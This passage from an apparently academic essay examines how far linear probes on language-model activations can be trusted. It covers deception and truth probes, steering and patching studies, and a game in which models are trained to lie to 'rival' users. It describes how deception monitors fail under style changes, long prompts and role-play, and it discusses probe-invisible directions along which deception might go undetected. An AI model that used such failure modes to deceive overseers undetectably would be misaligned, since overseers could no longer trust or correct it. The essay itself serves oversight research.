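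Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The newer result may not overturn this, because Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, while Rushing and Nanda used general text. But if the straight-line rule holds for the components upstream of a probe, the counterweights respond to rewritten inputs as well as to patches, so they cannot by themselves make the two tests disagree. The disagreement would then have to come from parts of the network that a rewrite changes but a patch does not.

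In Gemma-2-9B-it, patching both core neurons with their values from the opposite statement lowered the combined margin for correct verdicts from 9.50 to 4.38. The margin was still positive, so on average the model still favoured its original verdict, and other parts of the model may have supported it. A probe whose reading stayed the same after this patch might have been right about what the model as a whole represented.

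A tester can sort these cases by checking whether the network's answer changes. If neither the answer nor the reading changes, the patch may not have changed the property, so the pair is weak evidence about the probe. If the answer changes as predicted but the reading doesn't, the pair is evidence against the probe. If only the reading changes, later layers may have repaired the change, so the reading could be right about the state at layer 20 but wrong about the network's answer.

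### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

Neither test of sensitivity measures causal use, which is the dependence of the network's output on the information a probe reads. Probe A reads mostly the unused copy c, and its reading changes whenever the input does, but the network's output doesn't depend on c. To test causal use, researchers usually remove the information the probe reads, or steer the network by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, and then measure its behaviour. Several studies from 2026 found that the information easiest to read had little effect on behaviour.

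Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) examined a truth probe built with Bürger and colleagues' method. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly it affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped about 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score more than removing the shared ones did, with relative shifts of 0.24 and 0.05.

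The way Tiwari and colleagues chose the features guaranteed part of this contrast. Removing features that align with a probe will change its score if they are removed at the probe's own site, and features chosen for their influence on the answer should influence the answer. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent. The study is still good evidence that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses.

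Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared layers instead of features. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and images, their emotion probes transferred best from sound and images to text in layer 27. Steering towards joy in that layer raised a separate classifier's probability of joy in the model's writing by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering in four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55, which they describe as a 26-fold gap, but this compares four layers with one. Steering in layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as in layer 27. Layer 27 is also the model's last, so almost no computation follows the steering. In another of their three models, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for reading.

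Steering can fail even when the network seems to use the information. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to medical questions it usually answered correctly. A probe distinguished these from the model's other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7 percent it would have scored by always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 steering configurations Liu tried reliably corrected the errors. Yet erasing the information lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Liu's explanation is that the signal overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer correctly.

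A direction may also affect some behaviour but not the behaviour of interest. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates gains and losses someone has already settled from those still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take. The direction also separated them in new prompts, including some written by another model. But steering either way along it left the median wager unchanged and raised the average by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. When they instead asked the model to classify each case as settled or open, steering with a similar direction raised the share it called settled from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12.0 percent.

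Steering can also work when the answer is not readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks and 6 models. Adding a function vector to a model's activations makes the model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf checked whether the correct answer was readable in the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer in any layer. A trained non-linear probe found it in 5 of those 10. Only 3 combinations were readable but not steerable. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions rather than answers, so the answer may have been the wrong thing to look for.

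Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. Steering cut the average number of times Mistral-7B called a tool on a maths problem from 3.90 to 0.56. But the activations at the steps where models called tools did not line up with the steering direction as consistently as we would expect from a simple linear code. This suggests that a direction can be good for controlling a behaviour without being a good measure of it.

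None of these experiments tested whether individual readings were sensitive. Walsh and Barkett's direction could give perfectly sensitive readings of whether a prompt describes a settled loss even if it had no influence on wagers. A direction that controls behaviour could also give readings that fail when someone rewords the prompt.

### Which result should decide

When a probe is used to support a claim about the input, such as that a statement is false, the test with rewritten inputs should take priority over the patching test. The person relying on the probe will only use it on an unpatched network, so probes A and B serve them equally well. Failing the patching test is at most a hint about where to look for inputs on which the probe is wrong.

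Claims about an internal state are harder to test. Rewriting the text changes both the text and the state, so we can't tell which of them changed the reading. To support such a claim, a reading should have to pass both tests. If it passes the rewrite test but fails the patch test, we should accept the failure until someone finds a fault in the patch.

This may hold a probe responsible for remote possibilities, such as copies that no real input can separate, but people use probes mainly because they suspect that a model's internal state and its text might differ, as when it writes something it represents as false. If the two never differed, it would be easier to read the text. The best evidence comes from ordinary inputs that change the state without changing the statement, such as an added passage that corrects the network's mistake. Where researchers can find enough of these, the results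 should outweigh those of a patch, because they don't require intervening in the network's computation.

A claim about behaviour may be a prediction, such as that the network is about to answer "false". A researcher can test this by collecting runs in which the answer changed, whatever changed it, and counting how often the reading changed too. Suppose the answer changed in 150 rewritten runs and the reading changed in 135 of them, while the answer changed in 80 patched runs and the reading changed in 40. The 90 percent rate for the rewritten runs is the better guide to ordinary use. The 50 percent rate for the patched runs suggests that the probe relies partly on something that usually accompanies the answer without producing it, and that the prediction may fail when the two don't occur together.

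Someone may instead claim that changing what the probe reads would change the network's behaviour. Only an experiment on causal use can settle that claim, but a probe that fails the experiment can still be useful. In Liu's study, a related probe that estimated whether an answer was correct reached a modest AUROC of 0.61 on new questions. It still did better than the five other uncertainty measures in the comparison, and it could help decide which answers to withhold even though steering could not correct them.

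## Testing safety across nearby cases

A test of sensitivity needs only the closest case where the property is different, but a test of safety has to cover a range of similar cases. The researcher has to decide which cases to include, and that choice can determine the result. If a truth probe never errs on short English sentences but gets half of all French ones wrong, its readings may be safe for someone who uses it only on short English sentences but unsafe for someone who also uses it on French.

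### Declaring the neighbourhood

Philosophers who define safety by "nearby" cases often mean different things by the word. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, Hawthorne finds problems with several definitions. If a case is nearby whenever it has some physical chance of occurring, hardly any belief about the future is safe, since there is always a tiny chance of catastrophe. If nearby cases are those we are in danger of in the ordinary sense, someone who carelessly assumes that a lion won't attack has a safe belief if the lion is glued to the ground without their knowing it. If nearby cases are those most similar to the actual one, physics allows extremely similar worlds in which strange things happen, so even the bag of rubbish in Sosa's example might not reach the basement.

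Someone testing a probe faces much the same choice. They can sample real traffic, which reflects how likely each input is but may contain very few attacks. Or they can make a few edits at a time to the original input, which keeps the cases similar but will produce no prompts of a million tokens. Neither choice is neutral, so the tester should choose the neighbourhood based on how people will use the probe. The table lists some variations to consider for a probe that has returned "false" for "The capital of France is Rome".

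| Variation | Example | Include it if |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "France's capital is Rome" | the wording can vary, as it nearly always can |
| Typing errors | "The captial of France is Rome" | people type the inputs by hand |
| Language | "La capitale de la France est Rome" | users write in more than one language |
| Prompt template | The statement inside a quiz question or an email | the surrounding text is not fixed |
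| Conversation length | The statement after fifty other messages | the probe runs throughout a conversation |
| Topic | A false statement about chemistry | users choose the subject |
| Updated network | The same statement in the model's next version | the probe will stay in use after an update |

The last row needs justification because the network is part of the probe's method. An error on next year's version would come from a different method, so it wouldn't make today's reading unsafe. But an operator who plans to keep the same probe through every update has adopted a broader method, and errors on new versions count against the safety of that method.

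Each variation should appear both with and without the property. On Sosa's version of safety, the only errors that count against a reading of "false" are cases where the probe returns "false" for a true statement. Rewording "The capital of France is Rome" a hundred times can't produce that error, because every version is false, so those rewordings test adherence. To test safety, the researcher also has to reword true statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and check whether the probe ever returns "false" for them.

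The most informative cases lack the property but keep whatever usually accompanies it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that its deception probe fired far less on responses that had nothing to do with deception, and inferred that the probe might partly detect text about deception. The nearby cases used to test an alarm from such a probe should therefore include honest discussions of fraud and truthful answers that a model gives when someone pressures it to lie. Those used to test an all-clear should include deceptive answers that look innocent, such as misleading answers that contain only true statements.

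Related facts are another source of nearby cases. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose facts related to each of 2,000 questions, including prerequisites, logical implications and facts on the same theme. About eight facts per question remained after automatic screening and expert checks. The researchers tested models' answers rather than probes, but the same procedure would generate nearby cases for testing a probe.

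### Frozen and refitted probes

If a probe fails on French statements, refitting it to French activations tests whether those activations still separate true statements from false ones. Testing the probe that somebody is relying on requires keeping its parameters fixed.

A frozen probe can misread translated statements even when their activations keep all the information needed to tell true from false. The small probe with w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and a threshold of 0 gives a false statement's activation, (1.2, 0.4), a score of 1.5 and a true statement's, (0.3, 0.9), a score of −0.8. If translating the statements into French adds (−1, 0.5) to both activations, the scores fall to −1.0 and −3.3. The frozen probe then returns "true" for both, although the AUROC is still 1 and a lower threshold would separate them. If translation instead swaps the two entries of each activation, the scores become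 −0.9 and 1.0, and both readings are wrong. Refitting the probe to w = (−1, 2), with the same b, would restore the original scores.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted and tested probes on altered versions of true and false statements from four datasets. The alterations were typing errors, stray punctuation, negation (which reverses the labels), the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French and Spanish. In all, they used more than 2,000 probes and ten models.

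To measure how unusual each altered dataset was, they used the average perplexity of its statements. For a text with tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each token. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

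They compared linear and non-linear probes against P(True), a method that asks the model whether a statement is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original True-False dataset of simple statements. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the table gives the slopes of the fitted lines.

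| Dataset | Method | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| True-False | Linear probe | −0.43 |
| True-False | Non-linear probe | −0.46 (also given as −0.43) |
| True-False | P(True) | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | Non-linear probe | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA | Non-linear probe | −0.77 |
| MMLU | Non-linear probe | −1.76 |

Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised. With a single predictor, a slope standardised on both variables within one dataset could not exceed 1 in size, so these slopes must be scaled differently. They are better for comparing rates of decline than for predicting a particular AUROC. On MMLU, the decline also appeared among questions the model had answered correctly, so it wasn't simply due to facts the model had never learned.

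These figures come from refitted probes, so none of them is the error rate of a fixed probe. Haller and colleagues make this distinction because they wanted to know how robust the model's knowledge is, rather than how well a trained probe generalises. A probe fitted to clean statements could do much worse on mistyped ones than the refitted probes do, since the direction that separates true from false may have moved as well as weakened. It is unlikely to do much better, unless the refitted probes had too little training data. So if AUROC is low after refitting, a fixed probe of the same kind will probably do poorly too, but a fixed probe could still do poorly when AUROC after refitting is high.

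### New topics and new kinds of deception

The gap between frozen and refitted probes can be very large. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a deception probe to Gemma-2-9B-IT by pairing the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive. They then tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984 on a dataset where the model had been told to lie to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Probes fitted separately to each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

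Those high scores may come partly from cues specific to each dataset, but they show that another linear probe could have separated the answers almost perfectly where the original probe failed.

On the MASK questions, the original probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats an honest answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged much innocent fiction. Its flags are therefore unsafe for a model that often writes stories or speaks for a company.

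Across 2,000 probes, the instructions used in training explained 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, while the layer and the training facts each explained less than 3 percent. The original probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets. Choosing the probe that did best on separate validation data raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. A user can't make that last choice without knowing which kind of deception to expect.

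A frozen probe can also hold up in one new setting and fail in another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes that all scored at least 0.948 on data like their training data. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the AI Liar dataset, but the best reached only 0.706 on the Roleplaying dataset. The paper's proposed explanation is that honest and deceptive cases in the training data and AI Liar contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions before them, while in Roleplaying the answers themselves differ. The failure isn't inevitable, since a probe that Apollo Research fitted to a much larger model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

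How well a probe works on nearby cases also depends on the network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, each fitted to one of three question datasets and tested unchanged on the other two. Llama's probes beat always guessing the more common class by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on the others. On new datasets, the probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse on average than always guessing the more common class.

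### Style, language and negation

Changing only the style of a text can make a probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text but collapsed under eight changes of style. Adding varied styles to the training data fixed most of this, and the new probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the narrow training data had caused the failure.

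Some frozen probes do well without such help. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for binding errors, in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. In all six models, the probe kept an advantage over the model's own confidence in its answer when the test used new names and obligations, new distracting text or a new amount of interfering material. The average advantage was 0.100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.136. Each test changed only one of these, so the results don't establish how the probe would cope with several changes at once.

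*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transferred between languages. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting length. To rule this out, the transfer was repeated after the honest prompts were padded with neutral filler, which raised their average length from 42.8 tokens to 72.9, the same as the lying prompts. *Rift* also reports transfer between model families, but that test first converted each model's activations to a common code and rescaled them. It therefore tested the probe combined with those steps, rather than fixed weights applied directly to new activations.

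Negation was the main test in Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They applied contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe without truth labels, to 16 models. Their data paired harmful statements with harmless ones, in some cases by adding "not", and followed each statement with "Yes" or "No". If p is the probe's output for a combination, their contradiction index is

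p(harmless, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(harmless, No) × p(harmful, No)

The index is low if the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. For example, it is about 0.20 if the outputs for the two statements are 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No". If the outputs are 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", the probe accepts both statements and the index is about 0.77.

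As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This keeps an extra word in the sentence but removes the change of meaning, so a probe that still separated the pairs would be responding to something other than meaning. Scores should therefore have gotten worse, and they did in models whose representations had looked consistent, but not in the others. The experiment is less strict than a frozen test because they trained and scored each probe on the same four kinds of input.

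### Longer prompts and conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured errors at fixed thresholds rather than AUROC. Their probes flag when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts both to train the probes in the table and to choose the thresholds. For the long tests, they embedded attacks or harmless coding requests in large amounts of code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens.

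| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short attack in a million tokens of code hardly changes the result. MultiMax has 20 scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each. The other tokens therefore don't dilute a short attack's score, but a long harmless prompt probably has many more chances to contain a few high-scoring tokens. The rolling attention probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It worked well at both lengths.

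A probe's design determines which of its readings becomes unsafe. Suppose half the nearby prompts are attacks. For the linear probe, about 12 percent of all-clears are wrong on short prompts and 50 percent on long ones. For MultiMax, about 1 percent of alarms are wrong on short prompts and 45 percent on long ones, and that share would be far higher if attacks were rare. For the rolling attention probe, about 3 percent of all-clears and 1 percent of alarms are wrong on long prompts. However, it missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several messages, even though its training data included such attacks.

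What was said earlier in a conversation can matter more than the conversation's length. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual answers from false ones. They fitted it to yes-or-no questions, some of which followed a prompt telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. They included these questions to separate factuality from the answer the model was expected to give.

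Lampinen and colleagues then replayed conversations written by other models. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The direction still scored true answers as more factual than false ones for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but this reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal happened even though the researchers had chosen the layer partly for its performance in these conversations.

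The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95 percent. A probe using this direction would therefore have been wrong about the facts, though it might have correctly identified the position the model had adopted. The change was much smaller after science fiction stories, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. A researcher who lengthened conversations only with neutral filler could easily miss the problem.

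### Updated networks

An update can ruin a frozen probe without changing anything the model writes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical scores to every possible next token on every input, their final-layer activations are related by an affine map, under some standard technical assumptions. In symbols, the new activation is h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. To keep its old scores, a probe needs new weights and a new constant:

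w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

b′ = b − w′·c

Swapping two entries of every activation is a map of this kind. An update could therefore reverse the small probe's readings, as the imaginary French translation did, without changing the model's output.

Researchers can sometimes transfer a probe to a new model without collecting new labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compares transfer methods that use unlabelled neutral text, and finds that mean-shift probes, which rely on the difference between two classes' average activations, transfer best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports success with distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. If the transfer changes the probe's weights, the result is a different probe, and its safety needs a new test.

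### What a test without errors shows

Suppose a probe makes no errors on any of the nearby cases in the test. If its true error rate in that neighbourhood is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 percent and 300 cases, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a probe makes no errors on 300 nearby cases, the researcher can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 percent, because a probe with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n cases without an error is 3/n. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases, and a single error in 300 raises it to about 1.6 percent. No finite sample can establish the strict version of safety, which allows no errors.

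Only cases where the probe gave the reading under test count towards the 300. If a probe returns "false" for 25 of 60 nearby statements and all 25 are false, the bound on its error rate for that reading is 11 percent, not the 5 percent that counting all 60 would give.

The cases must also be independent. If a researcher writes 30 versions of each of 10 statements, and the probe tends to get all versions of a statement right or all of them wrong, the test gives little more information than 10 independent cases would. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 26 percent.

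Finally, the bound applies only to the neighbourhood the researcher sampled, in the proportions sampled. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model answered 995 questions correctly 30 times each, but its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent when they added misleading context to the prompts. The earlier successes were almost no evidence about the new prompts, even though they were good evidence about the original ones. A random sample is similarly weak evidence about how a probe will perform when someone deliberately searches for inputs that fool it.

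### Possibilities that no reading can rule out

Consider the hypothesis that a model is deceiving its user in a way that makes the probe return "clear". A "clear" reading can't be sensitive to this hypothesis, because the probe would return "clear" even if the hypothesis were true. A better probe doesn't help, since we can define the same kind of hypothesis for it.

A set of linear probes cannot register changes in activations along certain directions, which Lee and Kondor call its "probe-invisible subspace". For the small probe, (1, 2) is such a direction, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Adding it to the activation (1.2, 0.4) gives (2.2, 2.4), and the score is still 1.5. If activations have 4,096 entries, a single linear probe misses changes along 4,095 independent directions, and ten probes together still miss at least 4,086. Some form of deception might change activations only along the directions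 that the probes miss. Rewritten inputs and patches can show that familiar examples of deception change the score, but not that every unknown one would.

An all-clear can still be sensitive in the ordinary sense. If the model, had it been dishonest, would most likely have told a plain lie that the probe would have flagged, the belief that the model is honest passes Nozick's test, but the belief that it is not deceiving the user undetectably fails. Nozick accepted a similar result for people. On his account, someone can know that there is a tree in the garden without knowing that they are not a brain in a tank.

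Safety is less demanding than sensitivity here. If undetectable deception doesn't occur in any nearby case, it can't make an all-clear unsafe. But calling such deception remote needs a justification that the probe's readings can't provide. An operator whose model did deceive undetectably would see the same all-clears and could also call such deception remote. 3:16 AM raises the same worry about safety in general, that calling the brain-in-a-vat world remote may simply reflect what we already believed if we have no independent account of closeness.

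The evidence therefore has to come from outside the probe. An operator might compare the model's answers with facts the operator can check separately, look for actions that would make sense only if the model were hiding something, or use other monitors that don't read the same activations. Training can also change what probes detect, so the operator needs to know what training the model has had since researchers fitted the probe.

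## A worked case: a truth probe on a model that lies to some users

In a real deployment, it is often hard to know what was true, let alone what a deceptive model was trying to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) avoids both problems by using a game in which models tell the truth to some users and lie to others. The study includes changed inputs, nearby cases, steering and patching, so we can apply the tests to its probes in order. Jayabahu doesn't use "sensitivity" and "safety" in the philosophers' sense and didn't design the experiments around those concepts, so the verdicts here go beyond the paper's conclusions.

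### The game

Each trial begins with a system prompt that states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well gives allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. It replies with one letter, using a code in the prompt such as L for 0 and K for 1. The game draws new letters for every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

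Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The model earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. It earned 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a truthful one. Jayabahu ran the training three times with different random seeds, and all three models lied on every rival trial in the evaluation and told allies the truth at least 99.8 percent of the time. Other models were only instructed to lie to rivals, without this training.

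The probes are logistic regressions that read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its letter. A reading of "1" supports the claim that the secret bit is 1, which is about the world rather than the model's state or its answer. To catch a lie, a user would have to compare the reading with the model's reply.

### One set of labels, two meanings

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on ally trials only, labelling each with its secret bit. On these trials, the bit is also the answer the game prescribes, so labelling by prescribed answer would give the same labels. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". The table shows how three possible probes would respond to changes in an ally trial where the bit is 1.

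| Change | Probe for the true bit | Probe for the prescribed answer | Probe for the prescribed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit becomes 0 | changes | changes | changes |
| The two letters swap meanings | stays | stays | changes |
| The ally becomes a rival | stays | changes | changes |
| The bit becomes 0 and the ally becomes a rival | changes | stays | stays |

Ally trials contain only the first two kinds of change. Swapping the letters exposes a probe that reads the letter, but these trials can't distinguish a probe that reads the true bit from one that reads the prescribed answer. Held-out ally trials don't help, because the true bit and the prescribed answer match there too. Bürger and colleagues' affirmative statements left a similar ambiguity, which their negated statements resolved.

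Mallen and Belrose (2023) had already noticed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give. When they tested these probes on Bob's prompts, those in middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

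In Jayabahu's game, the ambiguity has an exact mathematical consequence. Because the labels are the same on ally trials, fitting a "truth probe" and fitting a "prescribed-answer probe" produce one and the same probe. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial where the bit is 0. Its AUROC as a truth probe is

A_truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

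On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the bit, so the trials that should score high are now those where the bit is 0:

A_answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The two AUROCs add up to 1 because any pair of scores in the right order for truth is in the wrong order for the prescribed answer, and a tie counts as half for each. For example, if the trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.9 and those with bit 0 score 0.5 and 1.4, only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth. The probe's AUROC is then 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A truth probe that scores far below chance on rival trials therefore scores equally far above chance as a probe for the prescribed answer, and its low AUROC for truth is no evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

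### Changing the input

At the last layer of the three reward-trained Gemma models, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three models.

These are rankings over many trials rather than flip rates over matched pairs, but we can still learn a lot about sensitivity from values this extreme. In one of the three models, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC was 0.000, so every rival trial with bit 0 scored above every one with bit 1. If this probe correctly reads a rival trial as "1", that trial's score is above the threshold. Any rival trial with bit 0 would score higher still, so the probe would read it as "1" too. The same argument works in reverse for a correct "0". So if the nearest alternative to a trial resembles the trials in the test, no correct reading of a rival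 trial is sensitive, wherever the threshold is.

For the probe fitted on both roles, every rival trial with bit 1 scored above every rival trial with bit 0, so some threshold would make the reading change whenever the bit did. But a user would depend on the probe's accuracy at its actual threshold, which Jayabahu doesn't report. The study also didn't retain the AUROC on held-out ally trials, so we can't check that the reading stays the same when an ally becomes a rival.

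Separating the two labels may not account for all of the difference between the probes' scores. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many trials, 700 against roughly 350, and the additional trials were labelled examples of the situation being tested. To find out how much separating the labels contributed, one would need to fit both probes on the same number of trials. The second probe's own score still shows that the true bit was linearly readable while the model was lying.

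The second probe is also not just the first with its sign reversed. Reversing the ally-fitted probe would correct its ranking on rival trials but make it wrong on ally trials. In four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions at the last layer had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a reversal would have given −1.

Fitting on allies doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Some of the reward-trained models never learned to lie properly and gave every rival the same value, whatever the bit was. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.815 in one such Llama model and 0.969 in a Mistral model. A second Llama model, trained on the same task with a different step size and batch size, did learn to lie to rivals, and the probe scored 0.056 in it. The ally data fit both outcomes equally well, so someone with only those data couldn't have known which kind of probe they had.

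The probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In the Gemma models, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 but began to fail at around layer 24 of 42, consistent with Mallen and Belrose's findings. Reading from a middle layer would have avoided the failure here, but relying on this for another model would be risky without rival trials to check it.

The same difficulty arises outside artificial games. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes datasets that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction while the incorrect "[11]" follows it. In another, earlier examples in the prompt make false answers more probable than true ones. Like the rival trials in the game, these cases show whether a probe tracks truth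 or the property that usually accompanies it.

### Nearby prompts

Jayabahu tested the effect of wording on Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed, not trained, to lie to rivals. The instruction had 15 versions, some mild and some emphatic. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one version and used it as the frozen probe for the other 14, then also fitted a new ally-only probe for each of them.

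| | Refitted for each version | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC on rival trials | 0.080 | 0.875 |
| Highest AUROC on rival trials | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC for the version with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |

The model's weights were the same throughout. The frozen probe shows no reversal in the model's representation of the truth, though someone who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that certain instructions caused one. For the version with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on allies would have warned a user who had the bad probe.

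Safety depends on whether the probe's readings are correct, and the frozen probe's reassuring scores measure only how well it ranks. Its accuracy on ally trials fell to 79.2 percent under one version of the instruction. If the probe could easily be used on prompts with that version, about one in five of its readings on those trials would be wrong even though the model was being honest.

These results also come from a different model and probe than the Gemma results. The Gemma probe that was fitted on both roles has not been tested across the 14 versions, so its perfect score and the frozen Llama probe's robustness don't show that any single probe has both.

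A larger change did test probes fitted on both roles. In this version of the game, the prompt never states the bit, so the model has to work it out. For example, the prompt might give queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and define the bit as 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. Jayabahu applied frozen directions from the original game to the new one. On the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen and refitted scores come from different sets of trials, and the model lied on only 23.5 percent of rival trials in this version. Even so, a user who kept the original probe would have been badly misled about a bit that another linear probe could read perfectly.

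Probes fitted on the harder version generalized better. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, a probe fitted on two of that version's four templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onward. But when every training trial used the "more than" rule, the bit depended only on which queue was longer. A probe fitted on those trials scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule changed to "fewer than". It had learned to track which queue was longer, and under the new rule that cue gave the opposite answer.

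Training the network further can produce similar gaps between frozen and refitted probes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Nabi in which one form of reinforcement learning preserved a refitted probe's accuracy but rotated its direction. It also cites work by Fel and colleagues in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterward. Jayabahu fitted the main Gemma probes after the reward training, so their scores don't show whether a monitor built beforehand would still have worked afterward.

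### Steering and patching

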